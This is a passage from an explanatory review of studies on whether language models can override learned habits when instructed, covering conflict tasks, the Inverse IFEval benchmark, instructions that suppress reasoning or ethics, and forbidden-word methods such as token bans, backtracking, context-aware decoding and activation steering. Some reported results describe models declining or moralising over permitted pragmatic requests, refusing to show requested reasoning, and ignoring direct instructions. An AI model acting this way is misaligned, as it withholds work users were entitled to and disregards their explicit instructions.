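### Stroop and flanker tests on other models

Studies with many more models can show how results change with model size. In *Measuring Cognitive Control Vision Language Models*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models that accept images on three classic conflict tasks and a harder variant of each, with 2,220 trials in total. They found that the models' results resembled those of people working under limited resources. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), apparently a later version of the same work, covers 47 models and 4,410 trials, including more realistic versions of the tasks.

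In the later version, every task produced a gap between matching and conflicting trials, and larger models generally handled conflict better. On the hardest conflicting trials, however, the larger models scored below chance and the smaller ones at chance. The smaller models were probably guessing, because of poor vision or because they had not understood the task, while the larger ones could do enough of the task to make the habitual mistake. Wei and colleagues' distractor hypothesis predicts this pattern for small and medium-sized models.

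Poor vision remains a concern in all of these studies. A model may detect that an image contains a red word and a blue word without tracking which word is which colour. Researchers call this the binding problem, and *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) uses it to examine the failures of such models.

A text-only test avoids the difficulty. In the text version of the Stroop task in *CogBattery* (2026), the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching trials to 55.5% on conflicting ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models wrongly answered with the word itself on 37.6% of conflicting trials, and people did so on 4.2%. About five-sixths of the models' errors on these trials were therefore the kind that habit predicts.

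The text version also has a weakness. An image sets reading, which the model has practised heavily, against naming a colour. In text, the colour presumably has to appear as a word too, so the model chooses between two words. A wrong answer may then show that it picked the wrong word from the prompt, rather than that it failed to suppress reading.

Across all models, the habitual error was about 33 percentage points more common than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was 8.9 points, and it appeared in just four of them. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), which used a text Stroop task as a control, reports perfect scores for two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, though this may only be because its version was easy.

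Researchers often use the flanker task alongside the Stroop task, but it has less to do with memorised habits. The participant responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. In an example from *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), the participant presses one key for X or C and another for B or V. "XXCXX" is a matching string because all its letters go with the same key, while "XXBXX" is a conflicting one. Models were nearly perfect on matching strings but got about 40–60% of conflicting ones right, compared with 93–96% for people.

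With two possible keys, guessing would also give about 50%. A model that always followed the neighbours would score close to zero, so many of these errors may come from difficulty finding the middle letter. Tokenisation could contribute, since a single token can contain several letters. In any case, no model learned in pretraining that X calls for a particular key. *CogBattery* found more interference than in people, but only among the 18 models that could do the matching trials properly.

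*CogBattery* also includes a go/no-go task, in which the participant responds to most signals but must hold back on some. None of the nine larger models ever responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so on 21.4% of those trials. However, the text version has no time pressure, and having to respond quickly is a large part of what makes the task hard for people.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

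Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse on long lists to the transformer itself. Patel told Dolan that a transformer has no explicit mechanism for giving a goal priority over a competing habit from the outset. Its attention can only impose a "soft constraint" on reading, whereas human executive control can inhibit reading. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest building such a mechanism into future models.

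The experiment does not establish this. Every model tested was a transformer, so there was no other architecture for comparison. At 20 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also right more than three times as often as GPT-4o, and their shared architecture cannot explain that difference. Differences in training, size or the component that processes images might. The much smaller effect in the larger models tested in *CogBattery* also suggests that transformers can overcome the habit, at least on a short text task.

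A soft constraint can still be strong, since a large enough drop in a word's logit leaves the word almost no chance of appearing. A long list gives a model more chances to slip, but that alone would not explain why individual answers became less accurate. In the models the study tested, either the influence of the instruction must have weakened along the list or the influence of the habit must have grown, but the study does not show that every transformer must behave this way.

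Patel partly concedes the point. He told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but he considers this "task-specific" and not the general control that people have. This narrower claim is reasonable, but testing it would require training a model on one kind of conflict and measuring whether it improves on others. More than a year of progress, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, had apparently not removed the problem, which is some evidence for Patel's view.

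GPT-5 can also avoid the problem by writing and running a program to identify the colours, and TechRadar reports that it then makes no mistakes. Patel regards this as cheating, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. He is right if the aim is to test suppression, because the program has no reading habit to overcome, but the method works well for someone who only needs the colours.

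## Tests that set an instruction against conventions learned in post-training

A model learns proverbs and the digits of π in pretraining, but a chat assistant's bulleted lists and neatly commented code probably come more from post-training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built around such conventions. It is named after IFEval, an older test in which a program can check whether the model followed the instructions.

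### Eight conventions in reverse

Zhang and colleagues, from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, had worked on fine-tuning data and noticed that annotators writing example replies always aimed for an idealised reply. They listed the conventions behind this ideal and wrote instructions that require the opposite.

| Type | Convention | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Questions have a correct answer | A multiple-choice sum whose answer, 1,520, is not among the options | 90 |
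| Intentional textual flaws | Spelling is correct | Reply in three sentences with one, two and three typos | 86 |
| Code without comments | Code has comments | Write a database export command without comments | 198 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten fitness tips with no list or paragraph breaks | 82 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answers are right | Answer ten easy questions, but only five correctly | 186 |
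| Instructional induction | Familiar problems need the familiar method | Two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? | 154 |
| Mid-turn modification | Instructions stay the same within a message | Withdraw several questions about gemstones, then ask how many sides a triangle has | 108 |
| Counterfactual answering | Reference texts are accurate | Answer from a passage that credits H. G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 108 |

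Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models generated many more, and reviewers checked them and calibrated a scoring rubric for each. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, but there may be only 506 different tasks because the process included translation between the two languages. Zhang and colleagues compare the tasks to IQ test puzzles and do not claim that the tasks are useful in themselves.

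A language model grades the replies. Zhang and colleagues checked its grades against grades verified by human experts, using two replies per question. The first version was right 88% of the time. They then picked the most accurate judge model for each type of instruction, adapted the template and added worked examples to the judge's prompt, which raised accuracy to 98%. If they used the same replies to pick the judges and to measure accuracy, the judges are probably a little less accurate than 98% on new replies.

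Some of the tasks also require skills unrelated to habit, such as counting. Claude Opus 4 had to put three typos in its third sentence but put in four, so it overcame the habit of correct spelling but miscounted. Likewise, if a model is told to answer five of ten questions correctly and answers six, it has broken the instruction, but it has not simply fallen back on correct answers.

### The scores

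Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models from 2025. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and "high" is a setting for how much they reason.

| Model | English | Chinese | Deliberately incorrect answers (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.66 | 76.52 | 78.85 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.72 | 76.02 | 75.27 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.22 | 70.62 | 58.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 40.28 | 43.28 | 21.86 |
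| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.42 | 35.94 | 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues also drew 32 replies to each question from five models and kept the best one. Four of the models then scored close to 90 or higher, and they conclude that the models can do the tasks. But a model that succeeds in only 7% of its replies has a 90% chance of at least one success in 32, so a model could get this result while breaking the instruction nearly every time. The judge's mistakes also add up over 32 replies. If it wrongly passed 2% of failed replies, independently each time, a question that the model never solves would still have a 48% chance of a pass.

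Newer models have improved only slightly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 77.1 for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Lite and 74.8 for GPT-5 mini. None of the nine scores on ByteDance Seed's website is higher than 80.9, which is about five points above o3-high. Zhang and colleagues published their questions, so even this gain could come partly from training on similar ones. ByteDance also helped to make the test, and its comparisons do not include the leading models of autumn 2026.

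### Whether fine-tuning causes the failures

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia" from fine-tuning. As evidence, they cite the poor scores of fine-tuned models such as the non-thinking Qwen3-235B. But all 22 models, including o3-high, had been through post-training, so the scores don't show whether fine-tuning or something else caused the failures.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a base model, which has had only pretraining. Its score would be hard to interpret because base models are bad at following instructions of any kind. Comparing P0 in the base model and in the finished assistant would be more informative. If the base model rarely gives advice as a list and the assistant usually does, the habit comes from post-training. One could also fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on replies with lists and the other on replies without them.

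Models probably learn some of the eight conventions in pretraining rather than post-training. A model can learn from web text that Arthur Conan Doyle wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the induction questions closely resemble altered versions of well-known puzzles. Formatting is more likely to be a habit from post-training. It was also much harder to override than some of the others. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B scored 21.72 on formatting in English but 85.37 on code without comments, a difference that the overall score doesn't show.

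The test also lacks a matched control. Zhang and colleagues compare the models' rankings on their test with those on IFEval. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B, for example, ranks 15th on their test and 5th on IFEval. This suggests that the two tests measure different abilities, but their questions differ in content and difficulty as well as in whether they require a model to go against a habit. A closer comparison would use the same request for advice twice, once with an instruction to use a list and once with an instruction not to.

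### Wrong answers on request

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.00 on 93 English questions. Developers also train models to be truthful, so a low score here could reflect a policy against giving false answers.

Most of the evidence suggests that a policy against false answers does not explain the failures. In the failure that Zhang and colleagues print, ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 was told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, but it answered all five correctly without refusing or commenting. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 26.16 on the Chinese questions, but such a policy should apply in both languages. Claude Opus 4 scored 90.32 in English and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.91, so training for truthfulness does not prevent a model from doing well at a harmless quiz.

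The printed failure comes from another model, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 scored exactly zero. The wording may also have contributed, since "You can only get 5 of them correct" is an odd way to ask for five wrong answers, and a model could take it as a prediction. The zero is strange because an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored 32.97. Reading the 93 replies would be necessary to tell whether the model refused, misunderstood or answered as usual.

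### Models that object openly

Declining is easier to recognise when the model gives a reason. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested six models on "reasoning suppression", the study's term for instructions to leave ethics out of an answer. The term is a little misleading, because the instructions do not forbid the model to reason or show its working. In one example, a user who has missed an important work deadline asks what to do, and the added instruction requests a purely pragmatic plan for damage control and self-protection, without dwelling on ethics or honesty.

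Each model answered 100 such prompts with the instruction and 100 without. The same six models then labeled all the replies without being told which model had written them. Each reply received the label most often chosen by the five models that had not written it. The table gives percentages of the replies to prompts with the instruction.

| Model | Objects but complies | Declines | Includes ethics without objecting |
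|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 18 |

In the first column, the model gives the practical advice but calls the instruction inappropriate. In the second, it gives ethical advice instead of the plan the user asked for. Opus 4.7 had the highest share of replies with ethical content, at 35%, but that share alone is a poor measure of how well it suppresses the habit. It objected openly in 25 of those 35 replies, which shows that it had registered the instruction. Llama gave all 18 of its replies with ethical content without objecting openly, so they could be ordinary slips.

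The first two columns are more reliable than the third. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was 0.90 on whether a reply resisted the instruction at all, but only 0.41 on the different kinds of compliance. This is partly because ethics and pragmatism overlap, since "your reputation depends on trust" can be sound tactical advice. The judges also saw a note on what each prompt was meant to test. In a repeat with a sample of these replies, removing the note changed noticeably more labels than asking again with the note.

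Without the instruction, the judges found at least some ethical content in 86% to 99% of replies, depending on the model, although they agreed poorly on the details. The habit is strong, but a plain instruction suppressed most of it in all six models. A model that openly objects to the instruction has not missed it, but the objection may itself be a habit from post-training.

### How reasoning first can help

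Of the six models, only DeepSeek-R1 included its reasoning in its replies. In 83 of the 100 cases with the instruction, the reasoning mentioned the ethical concern and then set it aside. In the other 17 it did not mention the concern, and in none of the 100 did it contain an objection. The 83 include cases where the reasoning only noted that the user did not want ethics discussed, so they are not strong evidence that the model had a concern and overcame it.

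Even a bare restatement could still help, because it puts the prohibition just before the answer, where attention heads can pick it up along with any plan for complying. A model that reasons can also draft a reply and rewrite any forbidden list before the user sees it. For some tasks, it can keep count of things such as typos or wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model reflect on what it learned in fine-tuning, but they did not examine the reasoning to check.

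Their scores do support a benefit overall, but it varies a great deal with the task. These are the English scores of Qwen3-235B:

| Type | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 21.86 | 58.42 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 21.72 | 57.91 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 35.66 | 56.59 |
| Counterfactual answering | 51.85 | 68.52 |
| Mid-turn modification | 59.26 | 64.81 |
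| Code without comments | 85.37 | 79.67 |
| Instructional induction | 46.75 | 40.26 |
| Question correction | 34.81 | 5.93 |

In Chinese, the thinking version scored higher on code and induction instead of lower, but it again scored lower on question correction. A smaller Qwen model showed the same decline in both languages. The thinking versions were therefore much more likely to accept a question that had no correct answer.

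In one example of this failure, Claude Opus 4 was given a multiple-choice problem about a cup that weighs 150 grams when full and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options were 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude worked out 75, remarked that the problem might be faulty, and then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers may strengthen the habit of picking an option even after noticing a flaw, because such training never rewards a model for rejecting the question. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has tested it on these models.

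The Qwen comparison is also weak because the thinking and non-thinking versions, judging by their names, are probably separately trained models, so their scores would differ for reasons other than the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a single Doubao model in both modes, and thinking again did better. In a third mode, the model chose when to think, and it did worse on the Chinese questions than it did without thinking.

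### When the reasoning is the habit

Another of the induction questions states that a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, adds figures for drag and acceleration, and eventually asks for the car's weight. The model had to suppress the habit of working out an answer, but Claude Opus 4 set up an equation of motion, solved it numerically and answered 91 kilograms.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied what happens when users try to stop this. Many models now have a switch that turns off their separate reasoning phase, but a model can still reason in the ordinary text of its reply. Length is a poor guide to whether it does, because one short equation can contain the decisive step while a long preamble contains nothing. Lei and colleagues therefore separated the final answer from any text before it and measured that text in three ways:

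1. They counted replies that contained only the answer.
2. They used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to score how relevant the earlier text was to the question.
3. They had GPT-5.5 decide whether the text contained an explicit step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count.

Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on an average of 98.8% of them. Agreement was automatic for the third of the sample that had no text before the answer, but it was nearly as high for the rest.

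The experiment covered six models and six standard question sets. The table gives the share of replies with explicit inference, first with the reasoning phase off or at its minimum, then with the added instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

| Answer format | Reasoning phase off | With strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
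| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open-ended figure with the reasoning phase off was 99.9%. This means that turning the phase off does not stop visible reasoning. It is not evidence of disobedience, because the prompt at that point asked for the final answer in a box but did not tell the model to give only the answer. Most people who ask a mathematics question would expect to see some working.

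The 62% is the better measure of violations, though it depends heavily on which models are included. The three Qwen models produced about 70% of the open-ended replies, and the largest and smallest of them reasoned visibly in 98% to 99% of their replies despite the instruction. The combined rate for the other three models is about 18%.

The question sets differ in subject as well as format, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same numerical questions in each format for Qwen3-32B. With the reasoning phase off, explicit inference appeared in 37% of replies when the model had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had four or more options, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. The model can check a proposed answer instead of having to construct the whole value, as it must for an open question.

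This fits the way transformers work. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can extend a calculation by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. An instruction to answer at once prevents this. If visible reasoning were only a habit, suppressing it would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy did stay nearly flat on yes-or-no questions, but on open-ended questions it fell by about 15 percentage points on average across the five models whose reasoning phase could be turned off completely. That average combines two very different outcomes. In the table below, GSM8K is a set of school-level math problems and MATH is a set of competition problems.

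| Model | Answer-only, GSM8K | Change in accuracy | Answer-only, MATH | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Models that followed the instruction lost much of their accuracy, while those that ignored it kept theirs. Given the same instruction, Qwen3-235B gave a bare answer to practically every yes-or-no question but to almost none of the GSM8K problems, so it probably didn't misunderstand the wording. Either the habit is much stronger on problems like those in GSM8K, or post-training has taught the model to prioritize a correct answer over following the instruction. Testing the model on problems it can solve without any working would help distinguish these explanations,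 because reasoning there would be purely habitual.

Lei and colleagues also tried a stricter method on four of the models. They started each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, which the model had to continue. Accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 83.78% to 32.76%, and the models often reasoned elsewhere in the reply. One reply had the whole calculation inside the box. Another answered "yes", reasoned, and then corrected itself to "no". Qwen3-4B wrote explicit inference outside the box in 98.9% of its open-ended replies, usually after a wrong answer.

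GPT-5 has the opposite habit of withholding its reasoning when told to show it. In a separate set of prompts, Jalal-Kamali asked for advice on everyday dilemmas and told the models to walk through their reasoning step by step. GPT-5 declined to share its reasoning but still gave the advice in 99 of 100 cases, and none of the other five models did this. Jalal-Kamali defined this category after reading GPT-5's replies, which makes a high count more likely, but the judges applied it without knowing which model had written each reply. A typical phrase was "I can't share my chain-of-thought", so this looks like a policy that OpenAI trained into the model. Lei and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5.4. When they turned off its reasoning phase and told it to think step by step, it still gave mostly bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

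## Experiments on forbidding a word while the model is running

Most of the tests above used an instruction to override a habit. The tests below compare instructions with changes to decoding and to the activations. Forbidding a single word makes these methods easy to compare, because a program can check whether the word appears.

### Whether an instruction backfires

Telling a model not to use a word doesn't guarantee that it won't, and can even make the word more likely. Mann and colleagues looked for this rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (2025). They built about 5,000 prompts from templates. One prompt contains a request for text about farm animals, followed by the instruction "Do not mention sheep" and a sentence about cows and pigs. Mann and colleagues computed the probability of "sheep" as the next word, without having the models write a reply.

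In the human experiments, cognitive load is a second task that occupies the person. Here it is the text between the instruction and the point of measurement, which was up to 1,024 tokens long. It was either related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or a restatement of the surrounding text. Mann and colleagues ranked the lengths within each model, so a load of 0 is the shortest and 1 the longest. They then defined rebound as follows:

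rebound at a given load = log₂ P(word at that load) − average log₂ P(word at the top 5% of loads)

A rebound of one bit means the word is twice as probable as at the longest loads. In eight of the models, a large rebound appeared right after the instruction. It peaked at about 13 bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which makes the word thousands of times as probable. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or even negative rebound. Mann and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning involved more synthetic data, but did not test this.

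These figures are weak evidence that the prohibition backfired, because all the prompts being compared contain it. They differ mainly in how recently the word appeared. Language models often assign higher probability to words that have just occurred, so "Sheep are woolly" might well produce a similar peak that fades with distance. Mann and colleagues also define a score that uses a neutral prompt of the same length, but this prompt omits both the word and the prohibition. At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, are also base models not trained to follow instructions.

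Mann and colleagues conclude that rebound grows with longer text and with text related to the topic, and that repetition helps suppression. Their detailed results fit these conclusions less neatly. In the eight models with a clear rebound, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range, whatever the kind of text. Related text produced the largest total rebound in only five of the nine models, and repetition produced the smallest in six.

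Mann and colleagues looked for the cause of the rebound by switching off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Most of the model's more than 1,000 heads had almost no effect on the forbidden word, but a few changed its logit by up to 4. At least 80% of the rebound came from 15 to 20 heads. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Switching off the amplifiers might therefore help, but they did not check whether the model then avoided the word in a written reply.

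Rana uses a better baseline, the same question without the prohibition. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the prompts where the model obeyed, or about one prompt in six overall. The effect was most damaging where the habit was weak, because naming the word could cause a violation that would otherwise have been unlikely. Of the 1,004 prompts with a P0 below 0.2, the model gave the forbidden word on 62, and on those the instruction had raised its probability by an average of 0.41. These 62 are by definition the worst cases, so the average increase across all weak habits is much lower.

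### Whether it helps to name an alternative

An instruction can also state what the model should write instead. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 and "unknown" has 0.01, a ratio of 95 to 1. A prohibition that lowers the logit of "Paris" by 3 reduces the ratio to almost 5 to 1, so "Paris" is still more likely. If the instruction also asks for "unknown" and this raises that word's logit by 3, "unknown" becomes about 4 times as likely as "Paris".

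Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* advises developers to ask for flowing paragraphs of prose instead of forbidding markdown, but it gives no measurements. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models obeyed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. The study suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". But "use X" may ask for what the model would have done anyway, and the study did not directly test whether adding "use Z instead" helps.

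*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. Models played users with traits, such as frugality or a taste for risk, that were supposed to affect only some of their answers. The table shows how well different instructions contained a trait's influence in 18 cases where it had spread to other answers.

| Instruction | Cases contained |
|---|---|
| Gives a default to follow instead | 14 of 18 |
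| States where the trait applies and gives a default | 14 of 18 |
| States only where the trait applies | 8 of 18 |
| Only prohibits the influence | 5 of 18 |

This is good evidence that an alternative helps, although the habit here is an attitude from the prompt, not a word learned in training. The advantage also depends on the task. When the models had to choose between two artificial options, A and B, even the combined instruction worked in only three of five cases.

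### Penalties and bans on tokens

If a token has probability *p* and the program that picks tokens subtracts a penalty *b* from its logit, the new probability is

p′ = p × e^(−b) / (1 − p + p × e^(−b))

A hard ban sets a token's logit to minus infinity. This reduces the token's probability from *p* to zero and divides the probability of every other token by 1 − *p*. The model can still produce the banned word using other tokens. The invented figures below show what can happen when a program bans the token for "Paris" with a leading space.

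| Next token | Before the ban | After the ban | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 0.950 | 0 | |
| " the" | 0.020 | 0.40 | the city on the Seine |
| " Par" | 0.015 | 0.30 | Paris, written as "Par" and "is" |
| " paris" | 0.010 | 0.20 | paris |
| " Lutetia" | 0.002 | 0.04 | Lutetia, the city's Roman name |
| All others | 0.003 | 0.06 | |

Half of the replies still contain the city's name, assuming that "is" always follows "Par". The ban multiplies the probability of every remaining token by 20, so a rare variant can become common when the habit is strong. Banning "Par" too would remove one way to write the name, but it would also block any other word that starts with that token, possibly including "Parliament".

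Such side effects add up when the list is long. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove overused words and phrases from the fiction of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. One method subtracted 100 from the logit of each pattern's first token, which amounts to a ban. If the tokeniser splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 patterns on the list, the writing became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. GPT-5 rated it 28 out of 100, compared with about 68 for the unmodified model.

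Paech and colleagues avoid this with backtracking. Their program lets the model write freely and checks the text for complete forbidden strings. When it finds one, it returns to the string's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws another token. At full strength, this removed every listed pattern, and the writing scored slightly higher than before. The method also works on sentence patterns, and removed every "not X, but Y" construction from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

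Backtracking is slow because the program throws away text and generates it again. It cut the speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though banning one word would presumably reduce it much less. Like a token ban, backtracking also depends on a complete list of what to ban. Paech and colleagues cite a translation benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or closely related word forms.

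### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

A penalty requires someone to decide in advance which tokens are unwanted. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, instead strengthens whatever effect the context already has. At each step, the program computes the logits with and without the context and combines them:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

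With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the context more influence.

In the Memo Trap proverbs, the context is the instruction, for example to end a quote with "early", and the rest of the prompt is the start of the proverb, "Better late than". Suppose that the logits are 6 for "never" and 0 for "early" without the instruction, and 5 and 4 with it. The instruction has a large effect, but "never" still has the higher logit. With α = 1, the adjusted logits are 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for "never" and 2 × 4 − 0 = 8 for "early", so the model now outputs "early".

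Shi and colleagues tested this on eight models, with α = 1 for the proverbs. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 57.1% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 37.1% to 57.3% for the largest GPT-Neo. FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions and had less room to improve, but its larger version still rose from 82.0% to 88.7%. In the OPT series, larger models gained more. All these models are old, but the results support the earlier suspicion that a model can respond to the instruction even when it scores low on Memo Trap.

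Context-aware decoding does not guarantee that the model follows the instruction. It amplifies whatever change the instruction makes to the logits, so it does nothing if there is no change and makes matters worse if the change is in the wrong direction. For example, if naming "Paris" raises its logit from 5 to 6, α = 1 raises it to 7. Memo Trap avoids this problem because its instructions name the wanted word. Rana's prompts name the forbidden word, which raised that word's probability in one in six of them, and context-aware decoding could backfire on those. Shi and colleagues did not test prohibitions of this kind.

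Context-aware decoding can also lower accuracy when the context and the habit agree. On ordinary questions with a supporting document, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3 points, although the other models improved. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a variant to prevent "neutral regression", which presumably refers to such losses.

### Changing the activations

Activation steering acts before the model has computed its logits. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in one respect, such as whether they contain an instruction. They average the difference between the residual streams and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction *u*. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this direction at one layer:

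steered residual stream = original residual stream + c × u

A negative *c* steers the model away from whatever the direction represents.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tried to stop small models such as Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B from using a given word. They first derived a direction from instructions not to use the word, but adding it to the models' activations made the word more likely. This is probably because every prompt with the instruction also mentioned the word, so the direction represented the word itself as well as the instruction to avoid it.

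Stolfo and colleagues derived a direction from 20 requests to *include* the word, then subtracted that direction. This reduced violations with or without a written prohibition. In one case, a model told not to use "step" kept writing "steps" in a software guide, and steering made it write "comprehensive guide" instead. Steering models towards particular formats usually lowered the quality of replies slightly, about as much as adding a written instruction did, but a few replies became repetitive or nonsensical.

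Another way to find a direction is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds an activation as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. To suppress a concept, a program steers away from its feature. Neither form of steering guarantees that the word disappears, because the model may also represent it in other directions, and later layers can restore it.

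### All the methods on the game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card, and others try to guess it. The forbidden words are the ones that come to mind first, so the player must resist habit to follow the instruction. The game also tests whether the description is still useful without them. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare instructions, bans and steering in Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the latter with and without reasoning.

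The instruction listed the forbidden words and ruled out words with the same root. The researchers tried two kinds of ban. The first blocked every token that might begin a forbidden word or one with the same root, before the model wrote anything. The second checked each finished word and backtracked if it was banned. For steering, they ran Gemma on the Italian for "The forbidden word is ..." and picked the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word. They then steered away from the average of those features at layer 29 of 34, without mentioning the forbidden words in the prompt.

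The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained a forbidden word or a relative of one.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 64.4 | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruction | 7.2 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| Token ban in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Steering | 43.3 | not tested | not tested |

Banning words in advance was the only method that stopped every violation, but it blocked far too many tokens. One card, for the exclamation *accipicchia*, forbids the phrase *per la miseria*. The program treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden words and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the start of *larghezza* ("width"). Backtracking allowed such words and was nearly as effective.

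Steering removed only about a third of the violations, possibly because it averaged the features of all the forbidden words. If five features of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average contains only a fifth of each. Steering against each word separately might work better. The comparison also puts steering at a disadvantage, because the steered model was not told which words to avoid. Candussio and colleagues did not test combining steering with an instruction, which had helped in experiments by Stolfo and colleagues.

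Under the bans, the models could still give away the answer by using the target word in their descriptions. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning did this in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% under the instruction and 12.9% with no restriction, so the bans account for only part of the 17.5%. No prompt told the models to avoid the target word, and adding it to the list of banned words would be an easy fix.

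### How well the descriptions worked

Candussio and colleagues had eight people guess the target from the models' descriptions. They guessed correctly from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban, 31% of those written with steering and 23% of those written under an instruction. The researchers suggest that a ban forces the model to paraphrase more precisely, while an instruction makes it overly cautious.

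This is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. If bans and instructions worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Leaked target words may also have made some descriptions written under a ban easier to guess.

The result for steering is even harder to interpret, because 43% of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word or a relative of one. These words are on the card because they are good clues. Candussio and colleagues think that steering removes the words but preserves the associations behind them. A simpler explanation is that steering often failed to remove the words. Comparing only the descriptions that obeyed the rules would help decide between these explanations.

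Steering also caused some descriptions to switch languages, which neither score measures. Of the steered descriptions that people read, 45% switched at least partly out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% under a ban and none under an instruction. Perhaps some of the chosen features represented Italian text as well as the forbidden word, so steering away from them also steered the model away from Italian.

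The researchers also used the two models as automatic guessers, checking whether the target's first token was among the ten most probable next tokens. These scores are not very informative. GPT-OSS-20B passed this check for only 2.1% of the descriptions it had written without reasoning under a ban, even though 17.5% of them contained the target word.

People were much better at the task overall. Other participants guessed the target from 85% of carefully written human descriptions and 95% of spontaneous ones. But 18% of the spontaneous descriptions broke the rules, nearly always with a relative of a forbidden word. Gemma followed the instruction well by comparison, and its main weakness was describing the target. Under a ban, it described *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. The description contains no forbidden word, but nobody could guess the target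 from it.

### When the task needs the word

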